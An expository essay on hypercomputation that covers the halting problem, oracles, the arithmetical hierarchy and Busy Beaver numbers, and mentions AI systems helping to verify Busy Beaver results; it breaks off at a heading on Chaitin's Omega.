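# What hypercomputation would give an advanced civilization, and what its impossibility would imply

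## Halting problems, oracles and what counts as a hypercomputer

Hypercomputation means computing things that no ordinary computer could compute, however much time and memory it had. A hypercomputer is a device that could do this. Nobody has built one, and many people who have thought about the physics doubt that anybody will. The idea is still precise enough to reason about, because mathematicians have known since the 1930s where the limit of ordinary computation lies, and they can name many questions beyond it. The best known is whether a given computer program will ever stop running.

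### Turing machines and the halting problem

The limit is defined by a machine that the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined in 1935. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the symbol in front of the head and the machine's current internal state (one of a finite number) determine what the head writes, which way it moves, which state comes next and whether the machine stops. According to *Introduction to Hypercomputation* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2000), Turing wanted the simplest possible machine that could do any calculation a human could do by rote, given unlimited time, paper and concentration. He also found that one "universal" machine can do the work of all the others if their rule tables are written on its tape as data. Today's computers are in essence universal machines with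 a finite tape.

Other ways of making "calculation by rule" exact turned out to pick out the same class of problems. The lambda calculus, a notation for functions devised by the American logician Alonzo Church, does so, and Borsten and Kim (2026) point out in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that even an idealised computer made of colliding billiard balls does. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every step-by-step method. Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, stress that the original thesis concerned human calculation and that people now use the label for several different claims. One of these is the *physical* Church-Turing thesis, which holds that no device can compute more than a Turing machine can. A hypercomputer would refute the physical thesis but not the original one.

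The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. No program can do this in general. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof in a few lines.

1. Suppose somebody had a checking program, H, which takes any program and any input and always reports, after a finite time, whether that program halts on that input.

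2. Using H as a component, write a new program, q. Given the text of a program p, q runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If H reports that p halts, q enters an endless loop. If H reports that p runs forever, q stops at once.

3. Give q its own text as input. If q halts on it, then H reported as much, and so q looped. If q runs forever, then H reported that, and so q stopped. Either way there is a contradiction, so H does not exist.

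Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every input, where each cell records "halts" or "runs forever". The diagonal cells record what each program does with its own text. The construction makes q differ from every row at that row's diagonal cell, so q has no row in the table. But if H were a program, q would be a program too and would have a row, so H cannot be a program.

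Hamkins and Nenu found that Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, contains neither that problem nor the word "halt". Turing's diagonal argument concerned programs meant to print digits forever. If some method could pick out all the programs that succeed, one could list them and compute a sequence that differs from the first program's output in the first digit, from the second's in the second digit, and so on. A program computing this sequence would belong on the list, but its output would differ from that of every program there. From this, Turing showed that no program can determine whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, which is essentially the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

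The contradiction depends on H being a program, because otherwise q could not be built from it and put into the table. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a device that gives correct answers for all Turing machines without being a Turing machine itself, and this is the only room it leaves for hypercomputation.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but no general method can confirm that a program runs forever. Anyone who had such a method could apply it to a program while also running that program, wait for one of the two to produce a result, and so solve the halting problem. Some endless runs can still be detected. Hamkins and Nenu note that if a machine returns to exactly the same state, with the same tape and head position, it will repeat the same steps forever. The hard cases are the programs that never repeat and never finish. A clever argument settles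 the matter for some programs, but others remain unresolved. Take a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted since 1742, amounts to the claim that this program never stops. After a trillion steps, an observer would know only that it has not stopped yet.

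### Oracles

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing supposed "some unspecified means" of solving a certain class of problems, "a kind of oracle as it were". He said nothing about how it worked except that it "cannot be a machine". An oracle machine, which he called an "o-machine", works like an ordinary Turing machine except in one special state. When it enters that state with a question written on its tape, the oracle moves it into one of two further states, depending on whether the true answer is yes or no. Turing then adapted his 1936 argument to show that oracle machines cannot answer some questions about machines with the same oracle, which is why oracles come in levels.

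Turing's oracle decided questions of the form "for every number, is there another number such that...", for instance whether a program goes on printing digits forever. The standard modern example is the weaker *halting oracle*, which decides in one step whether any Turing machine, started on any input, ever stops. A *hypercomputer* is any device that computes at least one function that no Turing machine computes, so a halting oracle is one kind among many.

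The halting function is uncomputable because no Turing machine gives the right answer for all of the infinitely many programs. A single yes-or-no question is always computable, because one trivial machine prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is right, even if nobody knows which. Any finite list of such questions is also computable, because some Turing machine contains a table of the correct answers.

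### Large computers, endless processes and oracles

A very large finite computer, a Turing machine, a process that runs forever, and an oracle are very different things, but people often confuse them. The Goldbach program is a good example for comparing them.

A finite computer, even one the size of a galaxy, has limited memory and so a limited number of configurations. After enough steps it must either stop or repeat a configuration. Whether it halts is therefore always computable in principle, though the number of configurations grows quickly with memory, and just 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90. The Goldbach program on such a computer would either find a counterexample or run out of room to write the next number. Borsten and Kim observe that no amount of extra time makes up for finite memory.

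A Turing machine has unlimited time and tape, but any answer it gives must come after a finite number of steps. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will eventually find one if the conjecture is false, but will run forever without reporting anything if it is true. A different program that searches for a proof might succeed, but this approach is not guaranteed to work for halting questions in general.

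Suppose the Goldbach search runs forever, with a display that reads "no counterexample" and switches to "counterexample found" if one turns up. The display changes at most once, and in the long run it is right. The same method works for every halting question, so in one sense endless time solves the halting problem. It doesn't help anyone who has to act on the answer by some date, because an unchanged display never rules out a later change.

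An oracle is different because it gives a final answer at a definite moment. An endless process would become an oracle if someone could learn its outcome in a finite time. Borsten and Kim give the usual thought experiment of a computer that takes half a minute over its first step, a quarter of a minute over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on. After one minute it has completed infinitely many steps, and if the Goldbach program has not stopped by then, it never stops. General relativity has a similar version. In certain curved spacetimes, a computer could run for an infinite time by its own clock, and an observer who ages only finitely could still receive any signal it sends. The computer is set to send a signal if the program halts, so if none has arrived by the end of the observer's finite wait, the program never halts.

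Quantum computers can compute only what Turing machines can. They attract talk of hypercomputation partly because the state of a single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, varies continuously and so seems to hold an infinite amount of information. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, explain why this does not make them hypercomputers. Describing n entangled qubits takes 2^n complex numbers, but a Turing machine can simulate the quantum computer by writing those numbers down to any precision it needs and updating them step by step. And by a theorem that Alexander Holevo published in 1973, nobody can read more than n bits out of n qubits. The simulation may be extremely slow, and most computer scientists expect quantum computers to keep an advantage in speed on some problems, but a hypercomputer must compute something that a Turing machine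 could not compute however long it ran.

### What a civilization would need, and whether physics allows it

A device could meet the mathematical definition of a hypercomputer and still be useless to its owners. To use it, they must be able to enter any question of the relevant kind, read the answer after a finite wait, and do this repeatedly with the same reliability.

Each of these requirements excludes something that people have proposed or might propose. An ideal source of random bits produces, with probability one, a sequence that no Turing machine could produce, but it doesn't answer any question we ask. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann described a neural network that can compute more than any Turing machine, but *Hypercomputation*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the extra power comes from connection strengths that are real numbers with unlimited precision, and that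 it vanishes if the strengths are fractions. Somebody would have to set those strengths to infinitely many digits before the network was useful.

The requirement that a hypercomputer give a readable answer should mean only that each question has a finite answer and that the answer arrives. A contributor to *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006), a discussion on a philosophy blog, objected that if computation may involve only values that people can observe, then even pi is excluded, since nobody can observe all of its digits. That is true, but a user never needs all of them at once.

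The relativistic scheme looks weakest on reliability, even in theory. Its owners would conclude that a program never halts if they received no signal, but a computer that broke down on its endless journey would send no signal either. Telling a working oracle from a faulty one is a hard problem in itself.

Known physics offers no accepted way of meeting these conditions. The relativistic route looked the most credible, because the spacetimes it needs are solutions of Einstein's equations, but Borsten and Kim calculate that quantum effects rule it out. In their calculation, the observer's gain in computing time can grow exponentially with the time she lives through, at a rate that depends on how much energy she can withstand, but it stays finite. The philosopher Jack Copeland, writing with Proudfoot, argues that Turing and Church made a claim only about people calculating with pencil and paper,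 which does not rule out other machinery. They describe a search for a physical oracle that could bring computer science a major advance or could come to nothing. Martin Davis took the opposing view in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (2004), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He wrote that Turing's model covers every device that the known laws of physics allow, and that the burden of proof therefore lies heavily on the hypercomputation side. Their positions are closer than their tone suggests, since Davis granted that some unknown process might make hypercomputation possible, while Copeland and Proudfoot call it "a big if". No working device has appeared in the quarter-century since, and Davis's position looks like the better forecast.

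Logic alone is unlikely to prove that hypercomputation is impossible. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) offers little hope of showing that it is contradictory in every possible world. The logician Philip Welch, quoted in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, compared such proofs to proofs that "fairies are logically impossible". Borsten and Kim describe a more promising form of the question. Each physical theory has its own version of the physical Church-Turing thesis, which may hold in one theory and fail in another. Ruling out hypercomputation would then require a theorem about some physical theory and strong grounds for thinking that this theory describes our universe.

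The relevant builder is a *technologically mature* civilization, meaning one that has developed every capability that physics and its resources allow, so the limits of present-day engineering are irrelevant. Such a civilization can build a hypercomputer if the laws of nature permit one and the materials are within its reach. Otherwise, further research will not give it one.

Two questions remain. If physics permits a usable halting oracle, what could a mature civilization do with it that it could not do with an enormous ordinary computer, and what would still be out of its reach? If physics forbids every kind of hypercomputer, how much does that limit what any civilization can know or do?

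## Grades of power beyond the Turing machine and the truths each would settle

What a civilization could do with a hypercomputer depends on how powerful it is. A halting oracle would settle Goldbach's conjecture at once, but it might not be enough for the twin prime conjecture. No oracle for questions about whole numbers, however strong, would settle the continuum hypothesis, which is about infinite sets. Logicians rank such questions by their logical form.

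### The arithmetical hierarchy

The scale covers statements about whole numbers. It counts how often a statement switches between "for every number" and "there is a number", phrases that logicians call quantifiers. Arbital's *Arithmetical hierarchy*, an introduction for people who don't read logical notation, uses examples like these:

- "2 + 1 = 1 + 2" has no quantifier, and a short calculation settles it.
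- "There is a number y such that y^9 = 9^y" is a Σ1 ("sigma-one") statement. If a Σ1 statement is true, a search through the numbers will eventually prove it. This search succeeds at y = 9.
- "For every number x, 1 + x = x + 1" is a Π1 ("pi-one") statement. If a Π1 statement is false, a search will eventually find a counterexample, but checking cases one by one never confirms it.
- "For every number x, there is a prime number larger than x" is a Π2 statement. Checking cases can neither confirm nor refute a statement of this form. With the quantifiers the other way round ("there is an x such that for every y..."), it would be Σ2.

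Each further switch between "for every" and "there is" raises the level by one. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can encode several, as 2^x · 3^y encodes x and y. A quantifier with a computable limit doesn't count, because a program can check the finitely many cases. "For every n above 1, there is a prime between n and 2n" is therefore only Π1.

The exact definition concerns sets of numbers. As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, state it, a set A is Σn if there is a computable test S such that k belongs to A exactly when

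∃k₁ ∀k₂ ∃k₃ ... S(k, k₁, ..., kₙ),

with n alternating quantifiers, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A set is Πn if the numbers outside it form a Σn set, and Δn if it is both Σn and Πn. The Δ1 sets are those that an ordinary program can decide.

A set amounts to an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, one for each k, and only such families can be uncomputable. The level of a single conjecture is therefore only an upper bound on the oracle strength needed to settle it, based on the conjecture's simplest known form. Somebody may later find a simpler form, or a proof.

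The American logician Emil Post proved that a set is Σn exactly when a program with an oracle for the level below can list its members, a result known as Post's theorem. A halting oracle therefore settles every Σ1 and Π1 question, a second-level oracle (which decides whether programs that use a halting oracle ever stop) settles every Σ2 and Π2 question, and so on.

A second-level oracle determines whether a program that uses a first-level (halting) oracle ever stops. It can therefore settle any statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that...", where a program can check the condition for a given x and y. To do this, a program goes through x = 0, 1, 2, ... and uses the halting oracle to determine whether a search for a suitable y would ever stop. The program stops at the first x for which the search would not. It therefore stops if and only if the statement is false, so knowing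 whether it stops settles the statement. Turing's 1939 oracle was second-level, and there are infinitely many levels above it.

### Conjectures that one halting query would settle

To put Goldbach's conjecture to a halting oracle, the owner writes out the search program from the previous section:

```
n = 4
repeat forever:
    found = no
    for each p from 2 to n/2:
        if p is prime and n - p is prime, then found = yes
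    if found = no, stop
    n = n + 2
```

The query is whether this program ever stops. If the answer is yes, the owner can find the counterexample by running it, though this may take too long to be practical.

The Riemann hypothesis doesn't look like a statement about whole numbers. It concerns the points at which a certain function of complex numbers equals zero. But mathematicians have shown that it is equivalent to a claim about primes, which *On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem* (2023) takes as its starting point. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let li(x) be a standard smooth estimate of that number. The hypothesis holds exactly when

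|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π for all x ≥ 2657.

A program can test x = 2657, 2658 and so on, calculating both sides of the inequality as precisely as it needs to, and stop at the first violation. So the Riemann hypothesis is Π1, and one query to a halting oracle settles it.

ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can serve as a foundation for nearly all of mathematics. It is consistent if no deduction from it ends in a contradiction. A program can generate every deduction in order of length and stop if one ends in "0 = 1", so the consistency of ZFC is also Π1. But ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. The same oracle would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of telling whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970 Matiyasevich completed the proof that no ordinary program can do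 this.

These programs are short. *The Complexity of Proving Chaoticity and the Church-Turing Thesis* (2010) shows that a Goldbach program for a simple machine fits into 540 bits. In *Evaluating the Complexity of Mathematical Problems*, Calude and Calude used program length to rank well-known statements. They put Goldbach's conjecture in the same class as Fermat's last theorem, and the Riemann hypothesis and the four colour theorem in classes of their own. Program length doesn't measure how hard a statement is to prove, and Calude and Calude caution that it gives no clue about how to solve an open problem. Fermat's last theorem took more than 350 years to prove, but a halting oracle would have settled it in one query, the same number it would need for a statement of this form that a student could prove in an afternoon.

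### Conjectures that may need a second-level oracle

The twin prime conjecture says that for every number n, there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. The Collatz conjecture is about a rule that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. It says that for every starting number, there is a number of steps after which repeating the rule reaches 1. Burgin, Calude and Calude (2013) classify both conjectures as Π2, unlike finitely refutable statements such as the Riemann hypothesis. P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some puzzles are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check, has the same form. It says that for every program and every exponent, there is a logic puzzle on which the program either gives a wrong answer or takes more steps than the puzzle's length raised to that exponent.

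A second-level oracle would settle each of these in one query. The owner of a halting oracle could still do a lot.

1. It could settle any individual case. For a given starting number, it could ask whether the Collatz sequence ever reaches 1, and it would get a definite answer.

2. It could search for counterexamples by going through the cases one at a time. If the Collatz conjecture is false, this search will find a counterexample for certain. If the conjecture is true, the search goes on forever. For P ≠ NP, a counterexample would be very valuable, because it would be a program that solves all the puzzles within a known time limit, with the oracle's guarantee that it never fails.

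3. It could test a stronger claim. "For every n above 10, there is a pair of twin primes between n and n²" is Π1, because its second quantifier has a limit. If the oracle confirms it, the twin prime conjecture is true. If the oracle refutes it, the conjecture remains open, and the owner can try a looser limit.

The third method is less useful than it may seem. If the Collatz conjecture is true, a computable limit on the number of steps exists, because a program could run the sequence from n and count them. But to use this as a limit, the owner would have to know that the program finishes for every n, which is the Collatz conjecture itself.

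Some evidence suggests that questions like Collatz can require a second-level oracle. Generalized Collatz functions use other multipliers and remainders. According to bbchallenge's *Generalized Collatz Function*, Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon proved in 2007 that deciding which of these functions always reach 1 is Π2-complete. This means it is as hard as any Π2 problem, so no halting oracle can solve all cases. But the result doesn't show that the original conjecture is hard. Kurtz wrote that it gives very little information about the conjecture, since a Π2-complete family must contain easy questions as well as hard ones.

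### What an ordinary machine can reach by running forever

Between the ordinary computer and the oracle are procedures that succeed in a weaker sense. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, considered procedures that may revise their answer any finite number of times. The last answer must be right, but nobody needs to be able to tell that it is the last. E. Mark Gold published the same idea, which he called limiting recursion, in the same issue of the journal. Logicians now call the questions these procedures can settle *limit-computable*.

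Putnam proved that these are exactly the Δ2 questions, the ones that a program with a halting oracle can answer. So an ordinary machine that can keep revising its answers eventually settles on the right answer to every question that such a program could answer in a finite time. *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) credits the standard form of this result, the Limit Lemma, to the logician Joseph Shoenfield.

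Suppose a program uses a halting oracle and finishes. An ordinary machine can imitate it by guessing that every program the oracle is asked about runs forever, while running those programs in the background. Whenever one of them stops, the machine corrects that guess and redoes the calculation. The original program makes only finitely many queries before it finishes, so after finitely many corrections the guesses it relies on are all right, and the answer never changes again.

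The Goldbach display in the previous section needed at most one revision. Other questions have no fixed limit on the number of revisions. Leike and Hutter point out that Δ2 is the highest level an ordinary machine can approach. Running forever doesn't help in the same way with Π2 questions. A machine that looks for twin primes could light a lamp whenever it finds a new pair, but the conjecture is that the lamp lights infinitely often, and no dark spell, however long, shows that it has lit for the last time.

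On any limit-computable question, an immortal civilization with ordinary computers would thus eventually settle on the same answer as one with a halting oracle, but it wouldn't know when its answer was final.

### Stronger machines

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Davis was answering in the post quoted earlier, compared ten kinds of hypercomputer in *Hypercomputation: computing more than the Turing machine* (2002) and found that they differ greatly in power. The weakest interesting kind is the accelerating computer described earlier, which fits infinitely many steps into a finite time. It can report that a program stops by changing a square on its tape from 0 to 1. Ord says that, strictly speaking, it can compute whether a program halts but not whether a program runs forever, because it can't change its answer in the other direction. Connecting its output to an ordinary computer that swaps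 the 0s and 1s would remove this limit. Ord concludes that if physics allows this much, it very probably allows a full halting oracle.

Machines at the other extreme can compute any function from numbers to yes or no. They contain an infinite table of answers, which somebody would have to supply. There are more such functions than finite descriptions, so nobody could ever request most of them.

An oracle for all arithmetical truth lies between these extremes. It settles statements with any number of quantifiers, so it is stronger than every numbered level. This doesn't contradict Gödel's incompleteness theorem. As Ord notes, the theorem applies to systems whose proofs a Turing machine can generate. No consistent system of that kind can prove all the truths of arithmetic, but this oracle isn't such a system.

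*Infinite Time Turing Machines* (Hamkins and Lewis, 2000) describes a machine that reaches this level and goes beyond it. It works like a Turing machine but can continue after infinitely many steps. At that point the head returns to the first square and the machine enters a special state. Each square keeps the value on which it settled, or shows 1 if it kept switching between 0 and 1 forever. The machine then resumes taking steps, and it can pass through infinitely many such stages.

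With this rule, a machine can easily settle the twin prime conjecture. It sets one square to 0, and each time it finds a new pair of twin primes, it writes 1 there and then 0. After infinitely many steps, the square shows 1 if there are infinitely many pairs and 0 if there are not. On an accelerating computer without such a rule, the same square would have no defined value at the end. The rule is a mathematical stipulation, and Ord grants that it makes the machine harder to imagine as a physical object.

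The machine can decide any statement of arithmetic by trying every possible value for one quantifier after another. It can also decide questions about infinite sequences. Hamkins and Lewis show how it can tell whether an infinite ordering is a *well-order*, meaning that every nonempty part of it has a smallest member. The machine finds the smallest member of the whole ordering, erases it, finds the smallest member of what remains, and so on. The ordering is a well-order if everything eventually disappears, and it is not if at some stage the machine's guess about the smallest member keeps changing forever. No oracle for arithmetic can solve this problem in general, even for orderings that a computer program can generate.

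### Why the continuum hypothesis is different

The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. Bjorn Poonen's survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) distinguishes two meanings of "undecidable". A family of questions, such as the halting problem, is undecidable if no algorithm can answer all of them. A single statement is undecidable from a given set of axioms if they can neither prove nor refute it. The continuum hypothesis is undecidable in this second sense. Assuming ZFC is consistent, Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that it cannot refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it cannot prove it.

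An oracle can settle some statements that are independent of ZFC, such as the consistency of ZFC. The continuum hypothesis is different because it concerns all sets of real numbers and can't be translated into a statement about whole numbers. Cohen's method, called forcing, shows why. It starts with a model of the axioms, a mathematical structure in which they all hold, and adds new sets, which can be chosen to make the continuum hypothesis true or false in the extended model. Forcing adds no new whole numbers, so every statement of arithmetic keeps its truth value. Even knowing every truth of arithmetic would therefore give no reason to favour either answer. The infinite-time machine can't settle the hypothesis either, because forcing doesn't change its answers to finite questions.

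A halting oracle could confirm that ZFC neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, and could check whether any proposed new axiom is consistent with ZFC. But if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent with either the hypothesis or its negation added, so a consistency check cannot decide between them. Mathematicians would need some other reason to accept an axiom that settles the question, and some philosophers doubt that there is a fact of the matter.

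### Knowing that a statement is true and having a proof

If a reliable halting oracle reported that the Goldbach program never stops, the oracle's owner would know that the conjecture is true but would have only a one-word answer, without a proof.

The oracle's owner could next ask whether a program that generates all the proofs in ZFC, and stops when it reaches a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, ever stops. If the answer is yes, the owner can find the proof without running the program. It can ask whether there is a proof shorter than 1,000 bits, then 2,000, and so on, and narrow down the exact length of the shortest one. Then it can ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and determine each later bit in the same way. A proof a million bits long would take about a million queries, and an ordinary computer could check it without the oracle.

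The proof may be too long to write down. No computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, an ordinary program could decide what is provable by checking every candidate up to that bound. Even with such a long proof, the owner could read any part it could specify. To learn whether the billionth symbol is a 1, for example, it would ask whether a program that finds the first proof and stops only if that symbol is a 1 ever stops.

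If ZFC contains no proof, the owner could learn this from the oracle and ask about stronger axioms. The owner would then know that a statement is true and that the standard axioms can't prove it.

More radically, Ord argues that what we can prove depends on physics, because a civilization with the right hypercomputer could generate every truth of arithmetic, and he counts such a machine as a system of logic. This seems to stretch the word "proof". A proof is normally a finite text that anybody can check step by step, and the set of proofs from ZFC is the same in every universe. Physics determines who can find those proofs and which truths people can learn without them. Knowledge gained without a proof rests on the physical theory that implies the hypercomputer works, so it is more like a measurement than a deduction.

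Even a proof that people can read may not explain why a theorem is true. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map on a flat surface, by using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians accepted the result but still wanted to know why it is true. The shortest proof found with an oracle could be just as unilluminating. The oracle would help most with this problem by quickly answering related questions. Before putting any work into a proof, its owner could learn whether a stronger version holds, whether the result survives without one of its assumptions, or whether a suggested lemma is true, though somebody would still have to think of the lemmas worth asking about.

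## Busy Beaver numbers, Chaitin's Omega and the reach of the axioms of mathematics

A halting oracle answers questions one at a time, but certain numbers contain the same answers. The best known are the Busy Beaver numbers and Chaitin's Omega. Announcing his survey *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the first hundred Busy Beaver numbers probably encode a huge portion of all interesting mathematical truth, "if only we could know those values or exploit them if we did". It is hard to learn the values, and it would also be hard to extract the truths from them.

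### Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced these numbers in 1962. BB(n) is well defined because there are only finitely many machines with n states. Each of the 2n entries in the rule table can be filled in 4n + 1 ways, so Aaronson counts (4n + 1)^(2n) machines. Some of them stop, so there is a longest run among them.

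Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell whether a given n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps. A machine still running after that has outlasted every n-state machine that halts, so it will never halt. For example, BB(4) is 107, so a four-state machine that takes a 108th step will run forever. An upper bound on BB(n) would also work, though the test would take longer. The test also covers programs with an input, because a slightly larger machine can first write the input on the blank tape.

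No program can compute an upper bound on BB(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. The Busy Beaver numbers therefore eventually outgrow every sequence that a program can compute.

### From 47,176,870 to numbers nobody can write out

The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group made up mostly of amateurs, proved in 2024 that no other five-state machine runs longer and then stops, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*. The group wrote the proof in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In July 2026, contributors finished translating it into Lean, another proof checker, which Marcelo Fornet had begun doing with the AI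 model Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

Nobody knows BB(6). The best lower bound dates from June 2025, when a contributor known only as mxdys found a six-state machine that stops after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 2↑↑4 is 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536. The triple arrow repeats the double arrow, so 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s.

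In a comment on Aaronson's post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Shawn Ligocki, who has long searched for these machines, explains how such a small machine can run for so long. The record holders all apply a fast-growing operation to a number, stop if the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by a fixed number, and otherwise repeat the process with the larger number. The five-state champion multiplies in each round, the six-state champion of 2022 exponentiates, and the current six-state champion builds a tower of powers.

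To find BB(6) exactly, somebody has to settle whether every six-state machine halts, including one that mxdys picked out in 2024 and the group named Antihydra. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give its exact behaviour. The tape holds two blocks of 1s, with lengths a and b. After 11 steps a is 0 and b is 4, and from then on the machine follows three rules:

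- If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above 0, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine stops.

The pair (a, b) therefore goes from (0, 4) to (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56) and so on. Antihydra stops only if odd values of b come up often enough to use up all of a. If b were odd or even at random, like a coin flip, a would rise by one every two moves on average, and the chance of ever stopping from a given a would be about 0.618^(a+1). That is half a percent when a is 10 and about one in 10^21 when a is 100. But the values of b are not random, and nobody has proved that Antihydra runs forever. The Collatz conjecture is hard for much the same reason, as its rule also depends on whether a number is odd or even. A halting oracle would settle Antihydra with one query.

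On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided six-state machines, or 1,303 if machines known to have the same halting outcome are counted separately. The equivalent list had 1,326 entries at the end of 2025, though part of the drop to 608 comes from grouping more machines together. Running a machine for long enough sometimes settles whether it halts. In February 2026, BusyBeaverWiki reported that one previously undecided machine had halted after 30,505,241,149,212 steps.

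AI systems did a growing share of this work in 2026 and, according to BusyBeaverWiki, were a large factor in September's faster progress. Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe one such system. It ran each machine for five million steps and looked for recurring tape patterns. The language model Gemini then wrote a short program to predict each pattern's next appearance. Gemini could also start the machine from a tape it chose, which matters because some rules are never used in the observed run. Its first program for Antihydra, for example, left out the rule for stopping. Once a prediction program had passed every test, the system wrote an informal proof and then a formal one in Lean.

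The system proved exact rules for eleven machines that nobody had analysed before and for fifteen that people had already studied in some form. It did not determine whether any of the eleven halts, but it reduced each case to a question about whole numbers, similar to the one about Antihydra. Hunters call a machine a "Cryptid" if whether it halts depends on a hard open problem. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally apply the word to the eleven under a looser definition, which requires only that the question remain open, so some of the eleven may turn out to be easy.

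### A machine that the standard axioms cannot settle

For some machines, the obstacle is the axioms themselves. The program described earlier, which generates every deduction from ZFC and stops if it reaches "0 = 1", can be built as a Turing machine M with n states. If ZFC is consistent, M never stops.

ZFC cannot prove that M runs forever, because that would prove its own consistency. It also cannot prove that M stops, provided that ZFC is *sound*, meaning that what it proves about whole numbers is true. Consistency alone does not rule out such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, so is the theory that adds the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", and that theory proves the false statement that M stops.

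ZFC also cannot prove any upper bound on BB(n). Suppose it proved that BB(n) is at most some particular number k. ZFC can also prove that M has not stopped after k steps, because this takes only a finite calculation. It could then prove that M never stops, which it cannot do. The argument assumes only that ZFC is consistent.

A straightforward version of M would have millions of states, by Aaronson's estimate. Making M smaller shows how soon the axioms give out, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the history:

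| States | Date | Builder | Formal verification listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none |
| 1,919, then 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none |
| 643, then 636 | July and August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none |
| 588, 549, then 432 | July and August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none |
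| 254 | 13 October 2026 | "Mira", with ChatGPT | Rocq, by Ketchersid with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq, with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, with Claude |

The 215-state machine now holds the record. The 2016 machine tested a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of searching for a contradiction directly. Friedman has not published his proof that the statement is independent of the axioms. Later builders wrote better compilers, which turn a readable program into a rule table, and left out axioms that don't affect consistency. For example, if ZFC contains a contradiction, so does ZFC without the axiom of choice, which means a machine can search the smaller theory.

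A mistake anywhere in a table of several hundred states could make the machine stop or loop for reasons unrelated to set theory. Formal verification guards against such mistakes, so the last three results are more secure than their predecessors, though they are also very recent.

The standard axioms of mathematics are enough to prove the value of BB(5) but not that of BB(215), and nobody knows the smallest n for which they fail to prove BB(n). In his survey Aaronson conjectured that this n is at most 20. After the record of June 2025 he wondered whether it might be as low as 7, 8 or 9. His only reason was that small machines had proved more complicated than he expected, so this is a guess. Stronger axioms would move the limit but not remove it, since every sound theory whose theorems a program can list has a number of states beyond which it cannot prove the values of BB.

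### Ten queries for 1,023 answers

The answers to many halting questions fit into far fewer bits than one per question. A civilization that wants to know which of 1,023 programs halt, but can ask a halting oracle only ten questions, should use them to find out how many of the programs halt.

1. It writes a program that runs all 1,023 side by side, one step of each in turn, and stops once 512 of them have stopped. It asks the oracle whether this program ever stops. The answer shows whether at least 512 of the programs halt.

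2. It repeats this with a new threshold in the middle of the remaining range. The number of programs that halt is somewhere from 0 to 1,023, which leaves 1,024 possibilities. Each answer rules out half of them, so ten answers give the exact number.

3. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have stopped. The rest will never stop.

Ten bits alone cannot pick out one of the 2^1023 possible patterns of halting and not halting among the programs, so the run in the third step is needed to identify the right one. The run always ends, but it lasts as long as the slowest program that halts. If that program is a simulation of the six-state champion, a step-by-step run takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. A civilization that asked 1,023 separate questions would have all its answers without any run.

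### Chaitin's Omega

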